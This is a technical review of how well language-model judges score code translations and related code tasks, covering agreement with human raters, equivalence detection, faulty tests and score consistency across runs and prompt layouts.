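A few very bad translations can make Pearson's correlation higher than Spearman's. Suppose people give five translations 1, 1, 4, 4.5 and 5, and a judge gives them 1, 1, 5, 4.5 and 4. The judge reverses the order of the three good translations. Pearson's correlation is 0.93 because the two bad ones score so far below the rest, but Spearman's is only 0.58. A milder version of this effect may explain why BatchEval's Pearson correlation is 0.81 and its Spearman correlation is 0.74. If so, the judge is better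 at identifying very bad translations than at ranking the good ones.

The sample is also fairly small. If the 150 translations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.81 would be about 0.75 to 0.86. They aren't fully independent, because each program has three translations, and a program that is hard to translate may lower the scores of all three. In the extreme case where each set of three counts as one observation, the interval would be about 0.69 to 0.89. The 0.81 is also the highest result among nine prompted judges, and the best of several noisy results tends to be slightly too high.

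Correlation depends on how much the translations differ in quality, as well as on the judge. Twelve models of very different sizes produced these translations, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. If the human scores had been spread half as widely and the judge's errors had stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.81 would have dropped to about 0.57. A team that uses a single strong translation model may get mostly good translations, and the judge then has to make finer distinctions. But current models are much better at coding than the GPT-4o of August 2024, so they may also be better judges. It isn't clear from the study which effect is larger.

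### Do the judge and the raters give the same number?

Correlation ignores constant differences, so none of these figures shows whether a 4 from GPT-4o means the same as a 4 from a person. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the judge and the raters gave the same score, but they do show the overall distributions. When all scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the human scores and those of the best judges both peak between 0.6 and 0.8, so a large constant difference is unlikely.

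A model's scores can have a similar distribution to the human raters' scores but still differ on individual translations. Prometheus 2's scores peaked at a similar point to the raters' scores, but their correlation was only 0.39.

*Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) found that judges scoring programs from 0 to 5 ranked them reasonably well but often scored them too low. The earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the judges' scores would have to move, on average, for their distribution to match that of the reference scores, was between 0.75 and 1.56. With an error of that size, a rule such as "accept everything from 4 upwards" would reject many sound programs.

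Human raters often give different scores too. In *M-GATE*, which used a five-point scale, two raters chose the same score 51% of the time and were within one point of each other 79% of the time. Wang and colleagues' raters correlated more strongly, but there were only two of them, and averaging their scores hides the translations on which they disagreed. They evidently didn't use only whole numbers, since one translation averaged 3.25. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026), people grade how idiomatic the Rust is and settle large disagreements by discussion. Discussion can catch a fault that only one rater noticed, whereas averaging would only lower the score by half a point or so.

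The large-model judges agreed with each other more than with people. On translation, their Spearman correlations were between 0.83 and 0.91 with one another, but between 0.62 and 0.74 with the human average. Three of the four judges used GPT-4o, but the fourth, which used DeepSeek-V2.5 from a different company, still correlated with the others at 0.83 or more. The judges therefore seem to differ from human raters in some of the same ways, so agreement between two judges is weaker evidence for a score than agreement between a judge and a person.

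### A close score with a missed error

Human raters gave the random number generator described earlier, one of the 150 translations, an average score of 3.25, and GPT-4o gave it a 3. Wang and colleagues present this as a success for the judge.

The C program squares its seed, 675248, drops the last three digits and keeps the six before them, so the first number it prints is always 959861. GPT-4o detected that the Python translation had lost this fixed sequence, but not that the translation can also return 1,000,000, one more than the C program's maximum.

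The missed error hardly matters here, because the extra number turns up about once in a million draws and the output is wrong anyway. In a program that used the number to pick an item from a list of a million, the same error would cause a rare, hard-to-trace crash. The score doesn't show that the judge overlooked the error, and a study that compares only scores would count this translation as near-perfect agreement.

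A test that compared the two programs' outputs would fail this translation almost every time, yet the judge and the human raters all placed it near the middle of the scale. The raters in this study read the programs without running them, as the judge did, so they could miss the same faults. If a rater and a judge both overlook the rounding fault in version A of the integer example, they both give it a 5, and their agreement raises the correlation.

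### Choosing the better of two translations

The researchers also had the judges compare translations in pairs. The three translations of each program make three pairs, or 150 in all, and the judges saw every pair in both orders. They could choose the first translation, the second, or a draw. The correct answer was the translation with the higher average human score, or a draw if the averages were less than half a point apart.

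| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| BatchEval with GPT-4o | 65.3% |
| G-Eval with GPT-4o | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompted once | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5, prompted once | 51.0% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% |

Wang and colleagues call these results disappointing and recommend scoring translations individually. Comparing the pairwise results with the correlations for individual scores isn't quite fair to the pairwise method, because both translations in a pair come from the same source program, whereas the correlations cover 50 different programs. A judge can raise its correlation just by giving lower scores to translations of harder programs, which doesn't help it choose between two translations of the same program. The human verdicts are also shaky, because a half-point lead is enough to make one translation the winner, and a single rater can create that lead by scoring it one point higher.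 Converting the individual scores into verdicts on the same pairs would have shown directly which method works better, but the researchers don't report this.

The paper also gives a consistency figure that can't be right as described. It defines "agreement" as how often a judge makes the same judgment after the two translations swap places, and reports 13.33% for plain GPT-4o, or 20 of the 150 pairs. For each of the other 130 pairs, GPT-4o's two verdicts would conflict, so at most one could be correct. That limits the number of correct verdicts to 2 × 20 + 130 = 170 out of 300, or 56.7%, but the paper reports an accuracy of 57.3%. The gap is much larger for BatchEval, which has a limit of 60.7% and a reported accuracy of 65.3%.

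The researchers may have counted how often the judge gave the same answer, such as "first", before and after the swap. A judge that picks the same translation both times has to change its answer from "first" to "second" when the translations change places, so a low figure would be a good sign. This would also explain why Llama 2, which did barely better than guessing, had the highest "agreement", at 78.67%, because a model that nearly always picks the same position would get a high figure. Either way, the 13.33% is not good evidence that GPT-4o switched to the other translation in most cases.

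### Other tasks with code

The same judges did worse when Wang and colleagues gave them other kinds of work:

| Task | The two human raters | Best prompted judge | Best reference-based metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code translation | 0.86 | 0.81 (BatchEval) | 0.34 (ChrF++) |
| Writing code from a description | 0.80 | 0.69 (DeepSeek-V2.5) | 0.66 (METEOR) |
| Summarising code in words | 0.74 | 0.26 (G-Eval) | 0.47 (ROUGE-L) |

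All the figures are Pearson correlations. GPT-4o's scores matched human ratings more closely than DeepSeek-V2.5's on translation, but less closely on code written from a description, where GPT-4o's correlation was 0.57. A team therefore can't assume that the best judge for one task is the best for another.

The code-writing task used functions from real projects, which call other functions in the same project. The judges had limited information about those other functions, and the researchers think this is why they did worse. The same problem could affect translation scores. The programs from Rosetta Code are mostly small and complete, so the judge has all the code it needs. A paragraph from a bank's COBOL system that calls ten other paragraphs is more like the code-writing task, and the correlation of 0.81 may not hold for it.

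The judges and the human raters scored summaries by different standards. GPT-4o gave 5 out of 5 to a summary that went through a function step by step, while the raters wanted something brief and gave it 2.75. But in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge* (2025), nine people rated about 1,200 summaries, and He and colleagues describe GPT-4's agreement with them as moderate to high. Two studies of the same task can thus reach quite different results when their data, raters and prompts differ. For translation, there is only the one set of 150 in Wang and colleagues' study, and no study from 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison.

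### How later papers use the result

In their October 2025 literature review, He and colleagues call LLM judges "particularly effective" for translated code. The only evidence they give is the 0.81 from Wang and colleagues. They attribute this result mainly to the models' ability to assess whether two programs are equivalent. That is plausible, but Wang and colleagues compared the models' scores with human scores and didn't check whether any of the programs were equivalent.

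Other researchers have interpreted the same numbers in opposite ways. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) cites the study for near-human results on translation. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) cites it as a reason to doubt that judges can simply replace people, because of the remaining disagreements and the differences between tasks. The second interpretation fits the data better because a third human rater would probably have reached 0.89.

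### Newer evidence from other code tasks

SWE-Judge combines the scores of several judging strategies. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) reports Kendall correlations of 0.60 and 0.70 between SWE-Judge's scores and human scores on two sets of generated code. BatchEval's 0.60 on translation matches the lower of these.

Agreement may be weaker on matters of taste, which count towards a fidelity score if the rubric covers style. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found consistent differences between the preferences of LLM judges and developers. The differences were significant on 6 of the 11 code quality themes it examined.

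The most detailed recent check comes from *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models fill in missing code. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores each completion from 0 to 10, with up to 5 points for relevance and up to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers first adjusted the judge's prompt using records of 10,000 completions that developers had accepted, edited or rejected. Three people then scored 450 other completions, 75 in each of six programming languages.

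The judge's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with the human average, ranging from 0.74 for C# to 0.87 for Python. The three human raters' intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.76, probably the consistency form. If that is treated as an ordinary correlation, a fourth person's scores would correlate at about 0.83 with the average of the three, so the judge matched the human average almost as well as another person would. However, the researchers chose the 450 completions to cover the whole range of scores, which tends to raise the correlation.

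Even so, the judge and the human average were more than 2 points apart on 50 of the 450 completions, or 11%. Kumarappan and colleagues went through them by hand:

| What happened | Completions |
|---|---|
| Judge too generous: missed a subtle logic error | 19 |
| Judge too generous: rewarded code that nobody had asked for | 12 |
| Judge too harsh: marked down brief but accurate documentation | 13 |
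| Judge too harsh: marked down correct code in an unusual style | 6 |

The logic errors included loops that ran one step too far or too short, wrong variables, and operations in the wrong order. The human raters spotted them from the surrounding code. A near-copy of a source program can easily contain such errors, and the model could miss some of them even though its scores have a correlation of 0.81 with the human scores.

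The judge could also be wrong about a whole group of completions. It gave Mistral Medium 3.5's C# completions an average of 9.26 out of 10, although none of them passed the tests. Mistral's completions in the other five languages passed between 34% and 45% of the time, so a single recurring fault probably caused the C# failures.

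## Do the scores show whether the translated program works?

No published study seems to have compared 1-to-5 fidelity scores with test results for the same translations. Wang and colleagues checked their judges only against human scores, and Zhang and colleagues didn't report how many program pairs at each score passed tests.

Levels 2 to 5 of the F2STrans rubric all require working code. If a judge follows the rubric, nearly every translation that scores 2 or more should pass its tests, and nearly every one that fails should score 1. A table of pass rates for the five scores would be an easy way to check how far this is true. Without such a table, the best evidence comes from related tasks, in which models judge whether two programs are equivalent or whether newly written code is correct.

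### Equivalence across languages

Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, asked nine language models whether pairs of programs were functionally equivalent. They built their dataset, PolyHuman, from solutions people had submitted to programming competitions. For each problem, in each of C++, Java and Python, they took two solutions that passed all the tests and one that failed. They counted a pair as equivalent if both solutions passed, and as non-equivalent if only one did. The models read the problem description and both programs, then answered yes or no.

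These are the results for pairs in different languages. Each range covers the different combinations of languages, with 500 pairs for each combination.

| Model | Equivalent pairs judged correctly | Non-equivalent pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-o4-mini | 81–85% | 87–93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62–64% | 86–92% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53–62% | 55–63% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 63–80% | 30–48% |
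| Llama-3.2-3B | 51–72% | 31–56% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 22–48% | 59–81% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 97–99% | 1–5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99–100% | 2–3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 1–2% |

GPT-o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, was clearly the best, but it still accepted 7% to 13% of the non-equivalent pairs. The last three models in the table accepted almost every pair, which makes them useless as judges, even though their overall accuracy would be high on a batch of mostly correct translations.

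Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which is about the size of the judge in the F2STrans project, accepted between 52% and 70% of the non-equivalent pairs. These figures suggest that the project needed to run the programs after scoring them, which it did.

GPT-o4-mini did much worse on harder problems when judging whether two programs in the same language were equivalent. On the easiest problems, it labeled 83.0% of equivalent pairs and 5.5% of non-equivalent pairs as equivalent, so that label was 15 times as likely for an equivalent pair. On the hardest, it labeled 54.2% and 33.3% as equivalent, so the label was only 1.6 times as likely. This model's "equivalent" label is therefore good evidence for simple programs but weak evidence for difficult ones.

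GPT-o4-mini was also more likely to wrongly accept a non-equivalent pair when the two programs were structurally similar, as measured by CodeBLEU. Plain textual overlap made no significant difference. CodeBLEU still had an effect after Sun and colleagues controlled for difficulty, length, language and whether the pair was really equivalent, but actual equivalence had a much larger effect.

That is worrying for translation, because a faulty translation usually looks a lot like its source program. Version A of the integer example rounds incorrectly but has the same loop and variable names as the C code. GPT-o4-mini can, however, find small faults in near-copies if the code is short. It was right 97% of the time on SeqCoBench, where researchers made each pair of Python programs by editing one to get the other. Some of those edits changed the logic but kept the text very similar. The programs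 averaged about 8 lines, while those in PolyHuman averaged 35 lines in Python and 110 in Java.

### What the models got wrong

Sun and colleagues studied the errors more closely by having GPT-o4-mini judge 900 pairs three times each. According to the test results, it gave the wrong answer at least twice on 81 pairs, accepting 46 that were not equivalent and rejecting 35 that were.

A prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning corrected 9 of these errors. The researchers went through the other 72 by hand and attributed 55 to the model:

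| What went wrong | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Missed a detail of the implementation, such as how a variable changes | 21 |
| Recognised a similar algorithm and stopped checking | 11 |
| Misunderstood a language feature or built-in function | 11 |
| Misunderstood the property that decides whether the programs are equivalent | 6 |
| Lacked mathematical or other specialist knowledge | 5 |
| Misunderstood what "equivalent" means | 1 |

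One program searched a sorted array with Java's `binarySearch`, which may return any matching position when the array contains duplicates. The model treated it as returning a particular one, and so accepted a program that gives wrong results for some arrays. A translator can easily make the same kind of mistake by choosing a library function that does nearly the same thing as the original.

In the remaining 17 cases, the fault lay in the dataset's labels, not in the model's answer.

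The researchers also gave the 81 pairs that GPT-o4-mini had got wrong to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. All three models got 24 of the pairs wrong. Both newer models got 19 right, Claude alone got 17 right, and Gemini alone got 12 right. Checking with another company's model can therefore catch some errors but miss others. However, some of the 24 shared errors could be among the 17 pairs with faulty labels. Because the test included only pairs that GPT-o4-mini had got wrong, it doesn't show how often the newer models make mistakes in general.

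The models in PolyHuman answered yes or no instead of giving a score from 1 to 5, and they had a description of the problem, which a fidelity prompt doesn't usually include. The two programs in each pair were also independent solutions, often with different algorithms. A sound translation that follows its source program closely should be easier to recognise as equivalent, but a faulty one may be harder to reject because it looks so similar to the source. Translation grading may therefore have a lower false rejection rate than PolyHuman and a higher false acceptance rate.

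### Verdicts on real translations

In *MatchFixAgent*, Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues (2025) checked whether 2,219 translated functions were equivalent to their sources. Four earlier systems had translated the functions, which came from 24 real projects and covered six language pairs.

MatchFixAgent checks each translation in several steps instead of using a single prompt. First, Claude 3.7 Sonnet examines six aspects of the two functions, including control flow, library calls and error handling. A coding agent then writes and runs tests in both languages, and a final step uses the results to reach a verdict. On average, this took about five minutes and cost $1.22 per translation.

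The four earlier systems had their own validation tools, which mostly ran tests. MatchFixAgent agreed with these tools on 72.8% of the translations where both gave a verdict. But both accepted roughly 70% of translations, and two validators that accepted 70% at random would agree 58% of the time.

People then examined 145 of the disagreements and sided with MatchFixAgent in 60.7% of them. MatchFixAgent was right in 84.1% of its disagreements with the tool from a system called Oxidizer, but in only 12.5% of those with the tests from the RustRepoTrans benchmark. Neither a model's verdict nor a test result is reliable enough to settle every disagreement on its own.

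The researchers also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same agent software without the six analyses and the test-writing step. They used 1,091 translations on which MatchFixAgent and the existing tools had agreed, and treated the shared verdict as correct. The simpler agent's accuracy was 42.3% lower, at about 58%. Accepting every translation would have been more accurate, since 79% of them were equivalent. On the 145 disagreements that people had examined, the simpler agent was right 51% of the time.

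This comparison favours MatchFixAgent because, by definition, it had judged all 1,091 translations correctly. But the gap is large, and a model given a fidelity prompt has to do even less work than the simpler agent did. Models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet may need less help.

### Yes-or-no verdicts on new code

More evidence comes from tasks where a model judges code written from a description. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' verdicts on 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions with test results. Models had written most of the code and people the rest.

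They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, reached 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. In Java, it accepted 72% of the correct methods but also 50% of the wrong ones. In Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones.

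The results were similar when the researchers included only functions that didn't depend on other code, so the models' inability to see such code probably doesn't explain the results.

Crupi and colleagues also tested whether the judges understood the code they had correctly accepted. They took 332 such programs and made two versions of each, one with a small bug and one with a harmless change, such as a renamed variable or a "for" loop rewritten as a "while" loop. In Python, GPT-4-turbo rejected 97% of the buggy versions but also 36% of the harmless ones. Its high detection rate therefore came partly from a tendency to reject changed code. Every translation is a rewrite, so a judge with this tendency could reject many correct translations.

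GPT-4-turbo is an old model, but newer ones have problems too. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (November 2026) tested how well models judge code they wrote themselves. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passing programs accepted and the share of failing programs rejected. The models scored between 57.2% and 74.4%, while random guessing gives 50%.

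From the published figures for one of the models, a version of Qwen3-Coder, it is possible to calculate how often it accepted each kind of program:

| Benchmark | Passing programs accepted | Failing programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 80% | 31% |
| BigCodeBench | 82% | 65% |
| LCB-Python | 72% | 24% |
| LCB-C++ | 53% | 26% |
| LCB-Java | 49% | 20% |

The same model was much more lenient on BigCodeBench than on the other benchmarks. It was also much better at recognising correct Python than correct C++ or Java. A team that checks a judge on translations into Python therefore can't assume it will have the same error rates on translations into Java.

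Even the strongest recent commercial models can be unreliable judges. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026), a study of coding agents, tested recent models as reviewers on about 1,090 cases each. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77.0% of the wrong work and rejected 7.8% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40.4% of the wrong work but rejected 58.4% of the correct work. It therefore accepted correct and wrong work at almost the same rate, which made its verdicts nearly worthless in this test. These rates probably don't apply to translation, which the study didn't test, because a broken assumption may be harder to notice than a wrong result in a short function.

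*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether different answers to the same coding problem were equivalent, and its verdicts were checked by running the code. Its precision, the share of accepted pairs that were equivalent, was between 93% and 97%. But precision depends heavily on the mix of pairs. If 90% of the pairs are equivalent, a judge that accepts everything has a precision of 90%. Gemini could therefore still have accepted a fairly large share of the pairs that were not equivalent.

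False acceptances add up if a team keeps generating translations until the judge approves one. Suppose a model can't translate a certain program correctly, and the judge accepts 5% of its faulty attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the judge accepts at least one of 32 is

1 − 0.95³² = 0.81

*Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) shows a similar effect in practice. The researchers compared versions of a small Qwen model, some of which wrote Python with invalid syntax. They counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. The versions' solve rates stayed clearly different when the researchers ran the code, but the gap had almost vanished by 128 attempts when a language model judged it. Checking the syntax first, or compiling the translation, prevents this kind of false acceptance with little extra work.

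### Scores from 1 to 5 and test results

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in *CodeJudgeBench* that is close to the one missing for translation. They took pairs of programs that language models had written for the same competition problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Ten judges then scored each program separately from 1 to 5. A useful judge should give the passing program a higher score.

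| Judge | Passing program scored higher | Same score | Failing program scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 46% | 47% | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39% | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 27% | 56% | 17% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21% | 47% | 31% |

About half the time, the working program and the broken one got the same score, so a rule such as "accept everything from 4 upwards" would either accept both or reject both. When QwQ-32B gave them different scores, it scored the passing program higher in 86% of cases. A single score was therefore much less informative than a difference between two scores.

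All ten judges were open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones might produce fewer ties. The F2STrans method of averaging the five scores, weighted by their probabilities, would also break many ties, though the better translation would not necessarily get the higher score.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that showing the judge both programs and asking which one is correct is better than scoring each separately. QwQ-32B chose correctly 77% of the time this way. Picking the program with the higher separate score, and choosing at random when the scores were equal, would have been right about 69% of the time, so ties explain much of the difference between the two methods but probably not all of it. The best of the 26 judges in the pairwise test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right in 82% of all cases and 62% of the hard ones.

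This method is little help to a team with only one translation, and it can also be inaccurate. *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (September 2026) tested a judge made up of several cooperating agents on the same benchmark. The judge rated the two programs equally good in 78% to 95% of comparisons, although one of them was always wrong. In one setting, its accuracy was 4.4%, compared with 43.7% when the researchers simply asked the same model for a verdict.

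An older study compared graded scores with test results more directly. Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CodeJudge*, included a method called ICE-Score, which asks a model for a score from 0 to 4. They used GPT-3.5 as the judge and counted only a 4 as a verdict that the code was correct. These are the results without a reference solution:

| Benchmark | Spearman correlation with test results | Correct verdicts |
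|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X (introductory problems) | 0.36 | 62% |
| APPS (competition problems) | 0.14 | 52% |
| BigCodeBench (many library calls) | 0.12 | 46% |

GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so the exact numbers matter little now. The drop from easy to hard problems is more interesting because GPT-o4-mini shows a similar drop in PolyHuman.

*An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* also compares scores with test results. On APPS, the correlation for its method, SWE-Judge, was 176% to 1,692% higher than for the alternatives. These percentages are so large mostly because some of the alternatives had correlations close to zero, so they don't show that SWE-Judge can reliably tell working code from broken code.

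### Building a score from a list of errors

Tong and Zhang's own method, CodeJudge, was an early attempt to tie the score to specific faults. The model lists the errors it finds and classifies each by severity, and a formula turns the list into a score between 0 and 1.

| Severity | Examples |
|---|---|
| Negligible | a different algorithm, a missing import, inefficient code |
| Small | failing to handle unusual inputs |
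| Major | an error in the logic |
| Fatal | undefined functions or variables, incomplete code |

In one example, a function should sort the letters in each word of a sentence, but it doesn't join the sorted letters back together. The model reports one major error, and the function scores 0.5. A correct function that uses a different method scores 1.0.

This solves one of the problems with the F2STrans rubric. Version B of the integer example, which is correct but has no explicit loop, would keep its full score, while version A would lose half of its score for a logic error. (A judge could also classify the rounding error as a failure to handle unusual inputs, which carries a smaller penalty.) But the score depends on which errors the model lists, so if it misses the rounding error, version A gets 1.0.

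Tong and Zhang compared these graded scores with developers' ratings of how useful the code was, not with test results. They used test results to check a simpler version of CodeJudge, in which the model analyses the code and then answers yes or no. With GPT-3.5 and no reference solution, its answers matched the tests 73% of the time on HumanEval-X, 57% on APPS and 55% on BigCodeBench.

They also examined 600 of its mistakes. In 53% of them, the model had misread the code's logic. In 26%, it had misunderstood the task, and in 21% it had faulted code for lacking error handling that the task didn't require. A translation judge could make the last mistake too, by marking down a translation for lacking a check that the source program also lacks.

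### When the tests are wrong

All these studies assume that test results show whether a translation works, but a correct translation can fail its tests. Rabbi, Saha and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Translation Accuracy*, ran 6,164 translations between C, C++, Java, Python and Go. About 600 of GPT-4o's translations failed, and they inspected 150 of those by hand. They attributed a failure to the test set-up if they could make the program pass without changing its code.

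Some C programs failed because the compile command left out "-lm", the option that links the mathematics library. Some Python translations ran out of time because the limit was meant for a faster language, such as C++. For one benchmark, a language model converted the Python tests into Java and introduced errors, such as a wrong expected result, in about 5% to 10% of cases.

Other failures are harder to classify. Some translations contained the right function but never called it, so the program ran and printed nothing. A judge that reads the function might reasonably give the translation a high score, even though the program doesn't work for the user.

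Many failures were real. For example, the remainder of −3 divided by 2 is 1 in Python but −1 in C and Java, so a translation that copies the "%" operator can give wrong results. The study doesn't report what share of the failures were false, so we can't tell how much false failures distort published results.

Even a few false failures can make a judge look much worse than it is. Suppose a team tests 1,000 translations and 100 fail, but 20 of those are correct programs that the team compiled with the wrong options. A perfect judge would accept these 20, so it would appear to have a false acceptance rate of 20% when compared with the test results.

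Faulty labels in PolyHuman account for 17 of the 72 apparent errors that Sun and colleagues examined. In 13 of these cases, the problem had several valid answers, so two programs could both pass the competition's tests while printing different results. The model had correctly classified them as not equivalent. In the other 4, the model had correctly identified a possible difference in behavior that the tests had missed. The researchers looked only at pairs where the model's answer persistently differed from the label, so the rest of the data may contain more faulty labels.

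Tests can also be far too weak. Before their experiment, Crupi and colleagues checked the tests for the 230 Java problems in their benchmark. An empty function passed the tests for 9 problems, and a function that only returned a fixed value, such as 0 or "null", passed for another 17. They removed these problems, but studies that use the benchmark without such a check may count useless code as correct.

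Even carefully written tests miss faults. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses 1,046 programs from a competition website that passed all the standard tests but failed when another user later found an input that broke them. A judge that rejected one of these programs before then would have been right, but a comparison with the test results would have counted its verdict as a false rejection.

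## Does the same translation get the same score twice?

A judge can give the same translation a 4 one day and a 5 the next. If the prompt was identical, the change comes from randomness in how the model produces its answer. The score can also change because someone edited the prompt in a way that shouldn't matter, such as listing the levels from 5 down to 1. *Self-consistency* concerns only the randomness, so a judge that always repeats its score on an identical prompt can still give a 4 with one layout and a 5 with another.

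### Where the number comes from

When the model reaches the place for the score, it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it gives 0.1 to "3", 0.5 to "4" and 0.4 to "5". If the software takes the most likely token, the score is 4. The F2STrans paper uses the weighted average instead, which is 0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.3.

The software can also draw the token at random, and the temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a temperature of 0 means always taking the most likely token.

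| Temperature | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 | Chance of a 5 | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 60% | 38% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At temperature 0 the judge outputs 4, which doesn't show that 5 was almost as likely. At temperature 1 the average score approaches 4.3 slowly. It is typically off by about 0.3 after 5 runs and about 0.14 after 20. Weighting each score by its probability gives 4.3 in a single run.

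That shortcut works less well if the judge writes its reasons before the score, because the probabilities then depend on those reasons. Version A of the integer example rounds some negative numbers wrongly. The probability of a 5 may be close to 0 in a run where the judge's reasons mention the rounding, and close to 1 in a run where they don't. The score looks certain in each run, so you have to repeat the whole answer to see that it can change.

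If the judge always misses the rounding, it gives version A a 5 every time, which is repeatable but wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found this pattern with essays. The judges' scores were highly repeatable, but each judge was too strict or too lenient in its own way. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs but changed each judge's average strictness by less than 1% of the scale.

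### Repeating the same prompt

No published study seems to report how often a judge gives the same translation the same 1-to-5 fidelity score. The closest evidence comes from other work with code. *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* had DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash score programs from 0 to 5, five times each. For the simpler prompting methods, the consistency form of the intraclass correlation between runs was above 0.77.

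An ICC of 0.77 still leaves room for noticeable changes. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, repeated scores for one program vary with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A translation near a pass mark of 4 could easily pass on one run and fail on the next. When the judge also planned its work and used tools, scores for individual programs were less stable because each step adds some randomness, but the overall benchmark results hardly changed between runs.

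Yes-or-no verdicts can vary too. In PolyHuman, 18% of GPT-o4-mini's verdicts on equivalence changed between runs. But a judge can be very consistent if the questions are narrow enough. *SWE Atlas* (2026) split the grading of answers about a codebase into small, self-contained criteria. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 510 of these criteria five times each and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them. This suggests that separate checks for rounding, loop limits and error handling would be more repeatable than one fidelity score, although nobody seems to have tested that on translations.

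More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a judge's verdicts more consistent. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) had a judge assess 400 code changes five times against a fixed rubric. Its verdicts varied less with reasoning turned off than with a medium amount. The comparison didn't measure accuracy, so the more consistent setting may have missed more faults.

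A temperature of 0 doesn't guarantee the same score either. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges the same prompts twice at temperature 0, on five benchmarks of summaries, chatbot answers and similar text. The second score matched the first in 64% to 98% of cases, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The lowest figures came from a ten-point scale, where there are more ways to differ. On the five-point scales, Gemma-4-31B repeated its score 91% to 98% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 73% to 89%.

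*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes the changes that remain at temperature 0 to the provider's computers. They process many requests together, and tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict at least once on 7 of 29 questions.

Switching to another judge usually changes the scores more than repeating the prompt does. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Three recent models graded 15 law exam answers three times each at temperature 0. Each model's agreement with itself across the three runs was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro, but agreement between the three models was 0.76 to 0.82.

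### Reordering and relabelling the levels

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (June 2025), Li, Dou and colleagues tested changes that don't alter the meaning of a 1-to-5 rubric. While grading a financial advice assistant, they had noticed that adding one example of an answer worth 4 to the prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

Their standard prompt listed the levels from 1 to 5, used ordinary numerals and contained no model answer. They then reversed or shuffled the levels, replaced the numerals with letters or Roman numerals, or added a model answer labelled as a 5. Five judges scored the same answers with each prompt at temperature 0. These are the shares of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses to varied instructions:

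| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 24% | 24% | 29% | 46% | 31% |
| Levels in random order | 23% | 31% | 26% | 35% | 28% |
| Letters E to A | 18% | 20% | 25% | 31% | 25% |
| Roman numerals | 17% | 20% | 29% | 33% | 22% |
| Model answer worth 5 | 46% | 39% | 38% | 36% | 35% |

Most changes were by a single point. When GPT-4o's score changed after the levels were reversed, it moved by 1.2 points on average.

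The score changes in the table reflect both the layout and ordinary randomness. The researchers ran the standard prompt only once, so they couldn't separate the two. In Kim and colleagues' test on the same benchmark, 6% of GPT-4o-mini's scores changed between runs with the same prompt. If the judges in the table vary about as much, layout explains most of the changes but not all.

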